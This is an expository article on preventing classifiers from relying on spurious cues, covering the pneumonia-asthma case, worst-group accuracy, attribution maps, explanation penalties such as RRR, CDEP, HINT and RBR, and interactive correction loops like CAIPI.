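# Using human feature annotations to keep models from relying on spurious cues

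## Shortcut features, human marks and attribution maps

A classifier is a program that learns to assign labels (high risk or low risk, waterbird or landbird) from examples that people have labelled. The labels don't include the reasons they are right, so a classifier can become very accurate by relying on a cue that merely tends to appear with the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One remedy is to have people mark the parts of the input that should not matter. The model is then trained to keep its outputs, or explanations computed from it, from depending on those parts.

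The usual example is a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked doctors about this, according to a conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than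 the rest. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent home people whose good outcomes depended on being in hospital. (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, retell the story with readmission as the predicted outcome; in the original account it was death.)

The team abandoned the neural networks and used logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it. The team could also have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for instance by deleting that feature, but they worried about what else the network might have learned that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, leading the network to rate them as low risk.

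Asthma in these data is a shortcut feature, or spurious cue, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A core feature is related to the label for the reason people intend, as a patient's respiration rate presumably is here. The training data alone are not enough to tell the two apart. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a modern readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that early or aggressive care explains those two as well, but that suspicion depends on medical knowledge and would need further investigation to settle.

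Photographs have the same problem. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined how common it is in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They define a core feature as one that is always part of the object and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear alongside it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. For each of 232 classes, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a network's prediction of that class. Crowd workers then judged whether each feature picked out the main object, a separate object or the background, and judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357 of them.

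A spurious feature in this sense isn't necessarily harmful, since a background that always accompanies the object will keep helping the model identify it. But some models rely heavily on such features. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious regions of images in the class "drake", a standard network's accuracy fell by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% when they added noise to the core regions.

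### Why held-out data do not expose a shortcut

Developers normally check a model on validation or test data, which they keep out of training. In most projects this data comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same spurious cue. The pneumonia test set held 4,352 patients from the same dataset as the training patients, and the asthmatics in both groups had benefited from intensive care. A model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would therefore have scored better on that test.

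In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once position was no longer tied to shape. The original pictures could be classified equally well by at least three rules, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures of the same kind can separate these rules, and nothing in the training data marks shape as the one the researchers wanted. Which rule counts as intended is, in their words, "clearly in the eye of the beholder". That information has to come from a person, or from data in which the cue does not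 predict the label.

Ordinary training makes no use of such information. It picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training examples,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. An average hides rare cases. Suppose 1,000 photographs show waterbirds and landbirds, and 950 of the birds appear against the background one would expect. One model goes only by the background. Another goes only by the bird and is right 90% of the time.

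| Group | Photographs | Accuracy, background only | Accuracy, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Average over all photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

By average accuracy the background model wins. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst, reverses the order: 0% against 90%.

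Real figures are less extreme but follow the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by pasting photographed birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem either.

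Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it and also uses it on validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. However, someone must already know the cue and label examples for it, and the measure can miss any cue that was not used to form the groups. It can also be sensitive to changes within a group. In the same paper, one competing method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group was changed.

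### What people mark

A mask records a person's judgement about one example, with a 1 for each input feature the person marks as irrelevant and a 0 for every other feature. For a photograph of a mole with a coloured patch beside it, the pixels of the patch would get a 1 and all others a 0. Ross and colleagues stack the masks of $N$ examples with $D$ features each into a table $A$, where a row of zeros means that nobody has marked anything in that example. They prefer separate masks to one list of banned features because a feature may matter in one example and not in another. The corner of a picture, for example, matters only when the object is there.

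A person can also mark what is relevant. Someone labelling a film review as negative might highlight the sentence that calls the plot tedious. Some systems take both kinds of mark. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter whose users can point out relevant words the system ignores and irrelevant words it relies on.

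Marks of irrelevance are easier to train on than marks of relevance because they set a definite target, which is that the feature should have zero influence. Marking a feature as relevant leaves open how large its influence should be, and Ross and colleagues chose to work with irrelevant marks partly for that reason. Unmarked features cannot simply be treated as irrelevant, because annotators rarely mark everything that counts. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) told annotators of film reviews that they need not try to do so. They then trained one classifier on the highlighted phrases alone and another on the reviews with those phrases removed. The classifier trained only on the highlights did worse, so the unmarked text evidently held a good deal of useful information.

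Marking a feature as irrelevant can remove its effect on a model's prediction but can't reverse it. Asthma raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, but in the data it appears to lower that risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting asthma's weight to zero or redrawing its effect so that it raises the predicted risk, and a mask can only do the first. Masks also suit cues with a specific location in the input. Singla and Feizi warn that their procedure may miss signals such as gender or race, which no heat map can outline.

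Marking every pixel of every image in a large dataset by hand would cost too much, so Singla and Feizi had workers judge a feature from five images and then used the network's activation maps to outline it in 65 images. Crowd workers mostly confirmed the results in further checks. In the extension to 1,000 classes, however, they confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the marks for spurious features, which matter most for removing shortcuts, were less reliable.

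### Attributions

Training against a mask requires a measure of how much each marked feature influences the model. An attribution is a score meant to measure this influence for each input feature. For an image, the scores form a heat map, called an attribution map or saliency map. Papers in this area repeatedly use four ways of computing attributions.

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A large value means that a slight change in the feature would move the output. The gradient takes little compute, but it describes only the model's behaviour near the input, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ alone raised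 the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, start from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output. The feature scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

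*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional networks, which are image networks whose layers produce grids showing how strongly various patterns appear at each position. The method weights each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. The resulting heat map is coarse, for example 14 by 14 cells for a whole photograph, so it can locate an object but not trace a thin outline.

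LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. It perturbs the input many times, for instance by hiding patches of an image or deleting words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model with few features to the results. Ross and colleagues found that LIME took 0.03 to 2.59 seconds per explanation on four small datasets, while an input gradient took about half a millisecond at most. The timings are rough, but a penalty during training needs a new explanation for every example at every pass, so the difference in speed makes input gradients the practical choice.

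Attribution scores differ from attention weights. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes attention weights as it produces its output. These weights set how much information each word or image patch receives from each of the others. Attribution scores are calculated separately to measure how the output depends on the input, and they can be computed for networks that have no attention weights. A word can receive a large attention weight and still make little difference to the output, because later layers may discard what it contributed. Papers use "attention" for both. Selvaraju and colleagues do so within a single paper, where "attention maps" are heat maps and "non-attention based models" are networks without an attention component. When a paper claims to have corrected a model's attention, it is worth checking whether the method changed the attention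 weights or the attributions.

### From gradient penalties to explanation penalties

Penalising input gradients is older than any of these explanation methods except the gradient itself. Ross and colleagues trace the idea to Drucker and LeCun, who showed in 1992 that a network can generalise better if training also keeps its input gradients small. Their technique, double backpropagation, adds the squared size of the gradient to the training loss. It uses no human judgement and treats all features alike, which is equivalent to a mask of all ones.

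The human judgement came from work on text. Zaidan and colleagues had one annotator go through 1,800 film reviews and highlight the phrases that supported each verdict, between eight and nine per review on average. They called these phrases rationales. From each review they made several contrast examples by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. They then required a linear classifier to be less confident about the contrast example than about the original. For a positive review $x$, a contrast example $v$ and a weight vector $w$, the condition reads

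$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu,$$

with $\mu$ setting the desired gap and some slack allowed for phrases that do not fit. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and with rationales on only half of the reviews it still reached 91.7%. Marking rationales roughly doubled the working time of three of the four people whom the team timed; the fourth took more than four times as long. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows that rationales help a classifier learn more from a given number of documents. It says little about shortcuts.

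Donahue and Grauman applied rationales to visual recognition in 2011, and other researchers built them into neural networks for text. According to Ross and colleagues, this work was either tied to a particular domain or did not fully connect the explanation a model generates with the constraint placed on it. In 2017, they combined human annotations with the 1992 idea of penalizing input gradients, applying the penalty only to features a person has marked as irrelevant. They named the approach "right for the right reasons", which later papers shorten to RRR. The reasoning is that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, forcing the explanation to match what experts know should make the behaviour match as well. Ross and colleagues knew that input gradients are not perfectly faithful, since a gradient can be zero far from the boundary between two classes even when the feature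 matters.

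## Turning marked features into a training penalty

Ross and colleagues turned the idea into a loss function with three parts. For $N$ training examples with $D$ features and $K$ classes, training minimises

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[-\log \hat{y}_{n,c_n} + \lambda_1\sum_{d=1}^{D} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2\Big] + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\big(\log\hat{y}_{n1} + \dots + \log\hat{y}_{nK}\big).$$

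The first term in the brackets is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $c_n$ is the correct class. Each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability of its correct class, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The sum at the end is weight decay, a standard term that keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

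The term multiplied by $\lambda_1$ is the explanation penalty. The gradient $g_{nd}$ measures how fast the sum of the logarithms of all the predicted probabilities changes with feature $d$, and the mask entry $A_{nd}$ limits the penalty to marked features. Squaring penalises positive and negative gradients of the same size equally. Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), also considers an L1 penalty, which uses absolute values instead of squares and favours gradients that are exactly zero.

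Each training step now takes two backward passes through the network. After running an example forward, the software uses the first backward pass to compute the input gradient, then uses that gradient to calculate the full loss. The second pass goes back through the full loss, including the gradient calculation, to find how each parameter should change.

Ross and colleagues could instead have trained the gradients to be large at relevant features. They decided against this, partly because a good model often has small gradients there. A clearly written 7 is still a 7 if one pixel of its stroke gets slightly darker, so the output of a model that recognises it confidently should hardly change. Requiring a large gradient would penalise that model.

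They also rejected deleting the marked features or banning their use, because people's marks can be imprecise. For example, a mask around a coloured patch might cover the edge of the mole. Under a soft penalty, the model can still use a marked feature if this lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. However, this means the model may also keep using a very predictive shortcut. Another option is to alter the marked features during training and require the prediction to stay the same, but then someone has to decide what counts as a sensible alteration in each domain.

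### Which output to differentiate

The loss uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and this choice matters more than it may seem. Take a logistic model with two classes, which gives probability $p$ to one class and $1-p$ to the other. Suppose it has a weight of 2 on a shortcut feature $x_s$. The penalised gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_s}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = 2(1-p) - 2p = 2(1-2p).$$

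The gradient of the probability itself is $2p(1-p)$. The table compares the two gradients for the same model and weight, at inputs where the model is more or less confident.

| $p$ | Gradient of summed logs | Squared | Gradient of $p$ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | −1.96 | 3.84 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

The two gradients respond to confidence in opposite ways. A penalty on the probability's gradient falls mostly on uncertain predictions and almost disappears for confident ones, so a model can reduce it by becoming more confident while still relying on the shortcut. If training multiplied all the model's weights by five, a prediction of $p = 0.9$ would rise to about 0.99998, and the gradient of the probability would drop from 0.18 to 0.0002, even though the shortcut's weight had risen from 2 to 10. Ordinary training also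 pushes the model towards greater confidence, because this lowers the cross-entropy on examples it already gets right. With the summed logs, multiplying the weights by five would instead raise the squared penalty from 2.56 to about 100.

Summing the logs also creates a problem at the decision boundary, $p = 0.5$. The penalty is zero there, even though a small change in the shortcut can flip the decision. (With more than two classes, the gradient vanishes where the model gives every class the same probability.) This does little harm in a logistic model, because each feature has one weight for all examples, and the penalty on confident predictions will shrink the shortcut's weight. But a neural network's sensitivity to a feature can vary across inputs, so it may stay sensitive to the shortcut when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

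Ross and colleagues tested these options and chose log-probabilities, which worked best. Using only the predicted class's log-probability gave comparable but slightly less stable results, and they suggest that discontinuities near the decision boundary may be the reason. In the logistic example, the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability jumps from −1 to 1 as $p$ passes 0.5. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would have a gradient of 2 at every input, so penalising that gradient in this model would amount to penalising the weight directly.

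### How strong to make the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. This fails if the validation data contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty, with $\lambda_1$ included, are roughly equal. They reason that a penalty of this size can push training away from solutions that fit the labels but rely on the marked features. In their test, accuracy on test data was highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When $\lambda_1$ was far too large, the labels had little effect on training and the model did no better than random guessing. They used $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most experiments.

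The rule of balancing the two terms is a heuristic, and the $\lambda_1$ it gives depends on when in training one compares them. In the logistic example, a correct prediction at $p = 0.9$ has a cross-entropy of 0.105 and a squared penalty of 2.56, so a $\lambda_1$ of about 0.04 would balance them. Early in training, the weight might be only 0.2 and the prediction 0.55, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.6 and a squared penalty of 0.0004. Balancing them then takes a $\lambda_1$ of about 1,500. Ross and colleagues plot accuracy against the initial sizes of the terms, which suggests comparing them at the start of training.

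Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) did not follow this rule in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They compared several explanation penalties and chose $\lambda$ for each by searching for the highest accuracy on test images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. This shows what a method can do when well tuned, but many developers won't have such images, and those who do could also use them to detect the shortcut.

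### Other attributions in the same place

Input gradients are only one possible choice. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the general form as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X\big),$$

where $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the model's attribution and $\text{expl}_X$ the attribution a person wants. Any attribution that is differentiable with respect to the model's parameters can go in.

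**Grad-CAM (RRR-G).** Ross and colleagues concede that input gradients are hard to interpret, and masks hard to specify, when single features mean little to a person, as single pixels do. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, therefore penalised the coarser heat maps of Selvaraju and colleagues, which come from the final convolutional layer. They applied the method to plant images, among other data. As Friedrich and colleagues write it, the penalty is

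$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_n \big(A_n \,\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(x_n))\big)^2,$$

where "norm" rescales the map. The method needs a convolutional network, and the mask and the heat map must have the same resolution. It is cheap because the gradient only has to travel back to the last convolutional layer and not all the way to the pixels. The price is precision: one cell of the map can cover both a cue and part of the object beside it.

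**Contextual decomposition (CDEP).** Rieger and colleagues' own method penalises groups of features. For a chosen group $S$, contextual decomposition divides the signal at every layer of the network into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else. At the last layer the class scores $g(x)$ are the sum of the group's contribution $\beta$ and a remainder $\gamma$. The penalty compares $\beta$ with a target $t$, which is zero for a group that should not matter:

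$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_n \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{n,S}) - t_{n,S} \big\rVert_1 .$$

Treating groups of features separately from single features makes it possible to address cues that no mask can outline. Rieger and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour gave away the label. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so masking the digit would remove both. But a single pixel carries colour and no shape, so they set the target importance of individual pixels to zero and left groups of pixels unconstrained. This partly worked. The target can also be nonzero. In a model that predicts reoffending, they increased the importance of race so that the network could learn how the other features depend on it. They aimed to make wrongful high-risk ratings less unequal.

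Rieger and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that CDEP uses fewer computing resources than gradient penalties because it needs no gradient of a gradient. On digits with a decoy square, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data and used 0.068 GB of memory, compared with 11.2 seconds and 0.046 GB for RRR. CDEP saves resources when a developer freezes the early layers of a pretrained network and trains only the last ones, because the software can then compute the early part of the decomposition once and store it. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, repeated the comparison on skin-lesion images while training the whole network, and found that CDEP was slower and used more memory than RRR. CDEP also requires a separate decomposition rule for each type of layer, which may make it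 difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

**Expected gradients and attribution priors.** Erion and colleagues were more concerned about saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients avoid this, but computing them at every training step is very slow, and the baseline is an awkward choice: a black image, for instance, makes every black pixel look unimportant. Expected gradients use other training examples as baselines and average over them:

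$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line between the two examples. The average can be estimated from samples, and Erion and colleagues found that one random baseline per example and training step was enough for their image experiments. The errors of single estimates average out over training. Using one baseline adds one gradient computation per step, and they found that the method needed nearly the same amount of computation as RRR.

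They also use "attribution prior" for any differentiable penalty on attributions, which covers more than masks. For images, they penalise differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels,

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_n \sum_{i,j} \big|\phi^n_{i+1,j} - \phi^n_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi^n_{i,j+1} - \phi^n_{i,j}\big|,$$

where $\phi^n_{i,j}$ is the score of the pixel at position $(i,j)$ in image $n$. Another prior gives related genes similar scores, and a third concentrates the scores on a few features. None of these needs marks on individual examples. They can cost accuracy, though: with a strong smoothness penalty, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 93% to 85% in return for better resistance to noise.

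Erion and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of attribution method matters as well as the penalty. When they predicted how leukaemia samples respond to drugs, the gene penalty improved predictions if they applied it to expected gradients, but made no significant difference with plain gradients. That experiment had no marked shortcut. On the decoy digits, which did have one, Rieger and colleagues found that plain gradients did about as well as expected gradients.

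**Influence functions (RBR).** "Right for better reasons", a method that Shao and colleagues published in 2021, brings in the way examples shape the model during training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) describes influence functions as a measure of how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. RBR uses a simplified version, built from the derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, which describes how a change in the input would alter the direction in which training moves the parameters. In Friedrich and colleagues' account, the penalty multiplies this influence score by the input gradient:

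$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_n\sum_d \big(A_{nd}\; I^{\text{influence}}_{nd}\; I^{\text{gradient}}_{nd}\big)^2 .$$

Because RBR multiplies the two scores, it still doesn't penalize a feature with a zero input gradient. According to Friedrich and colleagues, Shao and colleagues claim that RBR trains faster than RRR, gives better explanations and is more resistant to adversarial inputs. But the extra derivatives take a lot of computation, and influence functions are in some doubt. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) notes that influence estimates poorly predict what happens when one removes an example and retrains, and shows that an example's influence fades as training continues. RBR doesn't rely on such predictions, so these findings don't refute it, but they weaken the case that influence gives a deeper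 kind of reason than a gradient does.

**Rewarding relevant regions (HINT).** Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, a 2019 method whose lead developer was again Selvaraju, starts from the opposite kind of mark. Let $R_n$ be a map with a 1 for every feature that should matter and a 0 elsewhere. In the version Friedrich and colleagues tested, the loss is the squared distance between this map and the rescaled Grad-CAM map:

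$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(x_n)) - R_n\big)^2 .$$

Like RRR-G, it is cheap and needs a convolutional network. It also needs someone to outline everything in the image that ought to count.

Friedrich and colleagues used five of these methods to train the same small network on a dataset of handwritten digits and another of clothing photographs. Each image had a grey square in one corner, and the square's shade correlated with the label. The comparison did not include expected gradients.

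| Method | $\lambda$, digits | $\lambda$, clothing | Training time, digits | Training time, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 96 s | 95 s |
| RRR | 10 | 100 | 492 s | 489 s |
| RRR-G | 1 | 1 | 291 s | 284 s |
| CDEP | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 451 s | 445 s |
| RBR | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,009 s | 1,205 s |
| HINT | 1,000 | 0.1 | 286 s | 341 s |

The values of $\lambda$ mostly reflect the different scales of the attributions, so they are a poor guide to which penalty is stronger. HINT's values are more worrying because the best $\lambda$ for the clothing images was 10,000 times smaller than for the digits, even though the images had the same size and the same cue. RRR was the least sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$. Training with RBR, HINT or CDEP sometimes collapsed to random guessing, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the explanation loss to prevent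 it. CDEP needed the most GPU capacity. To limit computation, RRR-G looks like the practical choice for a convolutional network and a fairly large cue, and RRR for a small cue or data other than images.

### Finding other rules without a mask

All these methods assume that somebody has marked something. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call find-another-explanation. It trains a series of models and uses each model's explanations as the mask for the next:

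$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_1 = M_c\big[f_X \mid \theta_0\big], \qquad A_2 = M_c\big[f_X \mid \theta_1\big] \cup A_1, \;\ldots$$

The first model, with parameters $\theta_0$, is trained with an empty mask. $f_X$ is its input gradients on the training set, and $M_c$ marks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. With $c = 0.67$, which Ross and colleagues often used, the mask typically marked 2–5% of the features. The next model is trained with a penalty on those features, so it has to predict the labels another way. Each round adds its mask to the earlier ones, and the procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

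"Right for the Right Reasons" demonstrates the penalty on artificial pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule is enough to classify every picture, but models trained without the penalty always learned the corner rule. When the corners were penalised, a second model used the top row instead. A third model, penalised for using either region, had no rule left to learn and produced noisy explanations and poor accuracy.

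On the decoy digits, the second model was already as accurate as one trained on digits without the squares, even though nobody had told it about the squares. But more rounds did not keep helping, and by the last one some models had gone back to using the squares. When models sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure penalises whatever the previous model relied on most, whether that was a shortcut or a core feature. If the previous model relied on core features, the next one will probably be worse, so an expert still has to inspect the models and choose one. This may take much less work than marking examples, since there are only a few models to inspect, and Ross and colleagues suggest starting with the examples on which the models disagree. However, each model requires a full training run with the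 penalty, and the expert must be able to recognise from a gradient map when a model is relying on a shortcut.

### Penalising wrong reasons and rewarding right ones

The annotations for a penalty are usually easier to make than those for HINT, because it is easier to say that a coloured patch has nothing to do with cancer than to outline everything about a mole that does. But a penalty doesn't specify what the model should use instead, so the model can drop one shortcut and take up another that nobody has marked. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised coloured patches in skin images, they noticed in the heat maps that the dark corners of some photographs were a possible cue they had not known about.

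Rewarding the right region discourages such a move but does not reliably remove the shortcut. On the clothing photographs, HINT left accuracy on images with random squares at 58.2%, the same as ordinary training, while RRR raised it to 89.4%. One reason may be that HINT's formula weighs errors on all 784 pixels equally, and the square covers only 16 of them. HINT's target is zero at the square, so attribution there is penalized, but a network can match most of the map and keep the shortcut while adding little to the loss. An RRR mask puts the entire penalty on those 16 pixels.

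HINT's map also gives every unmarked feature a zero, which treats it as irrelevant. That may be acceptable when the object has a clear outline, such as a shirt against a black background. It is a poor assumption when annotators mark only part of what matters, as in the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues, where the unmarked text was informative too. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of mark and weighting each by how certain the annotator is, so that training would not push the model toward or away from features that nobody is sure about, but they have not tested this.

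## People correcting a model's explanations in a loop

The penalties described so far rely on marks made in advance, so annotators have to guess which cues a model will pick up, and even an expert may guess wrong. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning (XIL), which shows a person what the model relies on and asks for corrections. XIL builds on active learning, in which software picks unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. In active learning, the person never sees why the model gives an answer, so they won't notice when a correct label is based on a shortcut.

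### One image through the loop

Friedrich and colleagues divide the loop into four steps: select, explain, obtain and revise. An experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, illustrates these steps. They trained a network on 1,470 photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs. Some of the horse photographs, but none of the others, had a tag in the bottom left corner naming their source.

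1. Select. The software picks an image from a pool, in this case a horse photograph with a tag. It can pick at random or look for images on which the model is uncertain. Looking for uncertainty may miss shortcuts, because a model that relies on the tag will tend to be confident whenever there is one.
2. Explain. The model predicts "horse", which is correct. The software displays this prediction with a heat map, and the tag lights up.
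3. Obtain. The person confirms the label and marks the tag as irrelevant, and the software stores the mark as a mask.
4. Revise. The software adds the image, label and mask to the training data and trains the model again, here with RRR. Then it selects another image, until the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

Schramowski and colleagues trained one network without feedback and another with feedback marking the tags, then compared their heat maps, rather than going through the photographs one at a time. The second network's maps no longer highlighted the tag. Its test accuracy was 73%, compared with 78% for the first. Losing a useful cue would explain the drop if the test photographs had tags too, but the penalty may also have made the network worse at recognising animals. The heat maps can't distinguish between these explanations, because the training acted directly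 on the gradients used to produce them.

### CAIPI and its counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's version of the loop is an algorithm called CAIPI. (It uses LIME for its explanations, and caipirinhas contain limes.) What CAIPI asks of the person depends on the case. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, it asks for nothing. If the prediction is wrong, it asks for the correct label and ignores the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, it asks which parts of the explanation are irrelevant. The correction is the set

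$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the person considers component } j \text{ irrelevant} \,\},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$, such as a word or an image patch, in LIME's simple model. LIME displays only a few components, so a shortcut that doesn't make the list gets no correction.

CAIPI then makes $c$ copies of the input for each marked component, changing that component but keeping the label. For the horse photograph, it could replace the tag with random pixels in several copies, all labelled "horse". Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples, because they contradict the rule that a horse photograph has a tag. Instead of random values, CAIPI can also use a chosen alternative or the same component from another training example of the same class. That last option looks risky when the marked component is a shortcut, since another horse photograph may well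 have a tag in the same place.

A linear classifier with two features shows why this works. Let

$$f(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + b,$$

where only $\phi_1$ is relevant. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, requires $f(x) \geq 1$ for every positive example. Take two copies of a positive example that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with values $s$ and $s'$. If both copies lie exactly on the margin, $f$ equals 1 for each, and subtracting one equation from the other gives $w_2(s - s') = 0$. The weight $w_2$ must therefore be zero. Copies that lie beyond the margin don't constrain the weights, so in practice the counterexamples push $w_2$ towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

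In this model $w_2$ is also the gradient of $f$ with respect to $\phi_2$, so a gradient penalty would shrink the same number. The two methods differ more in practice. Counterexamples work with any classifier, including ones without gradients, and leave the training code unchanged. But as Ross and colleagues noted about altering inputs, someone has to choose the alteration, which is easy for a patch in a corner and harder for a word in a sentence. Teso and Kersting tried both approaches on clothing photographs with a shaded square in one corner. Accuracy on images with random squares was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with three or five. RRR also reached 85%, but without adding images, whereas five counterexamples per image make the training set six times as large. Friedrich and colleagues found that counterexamples also needed considerably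 more marked images than RRR did.

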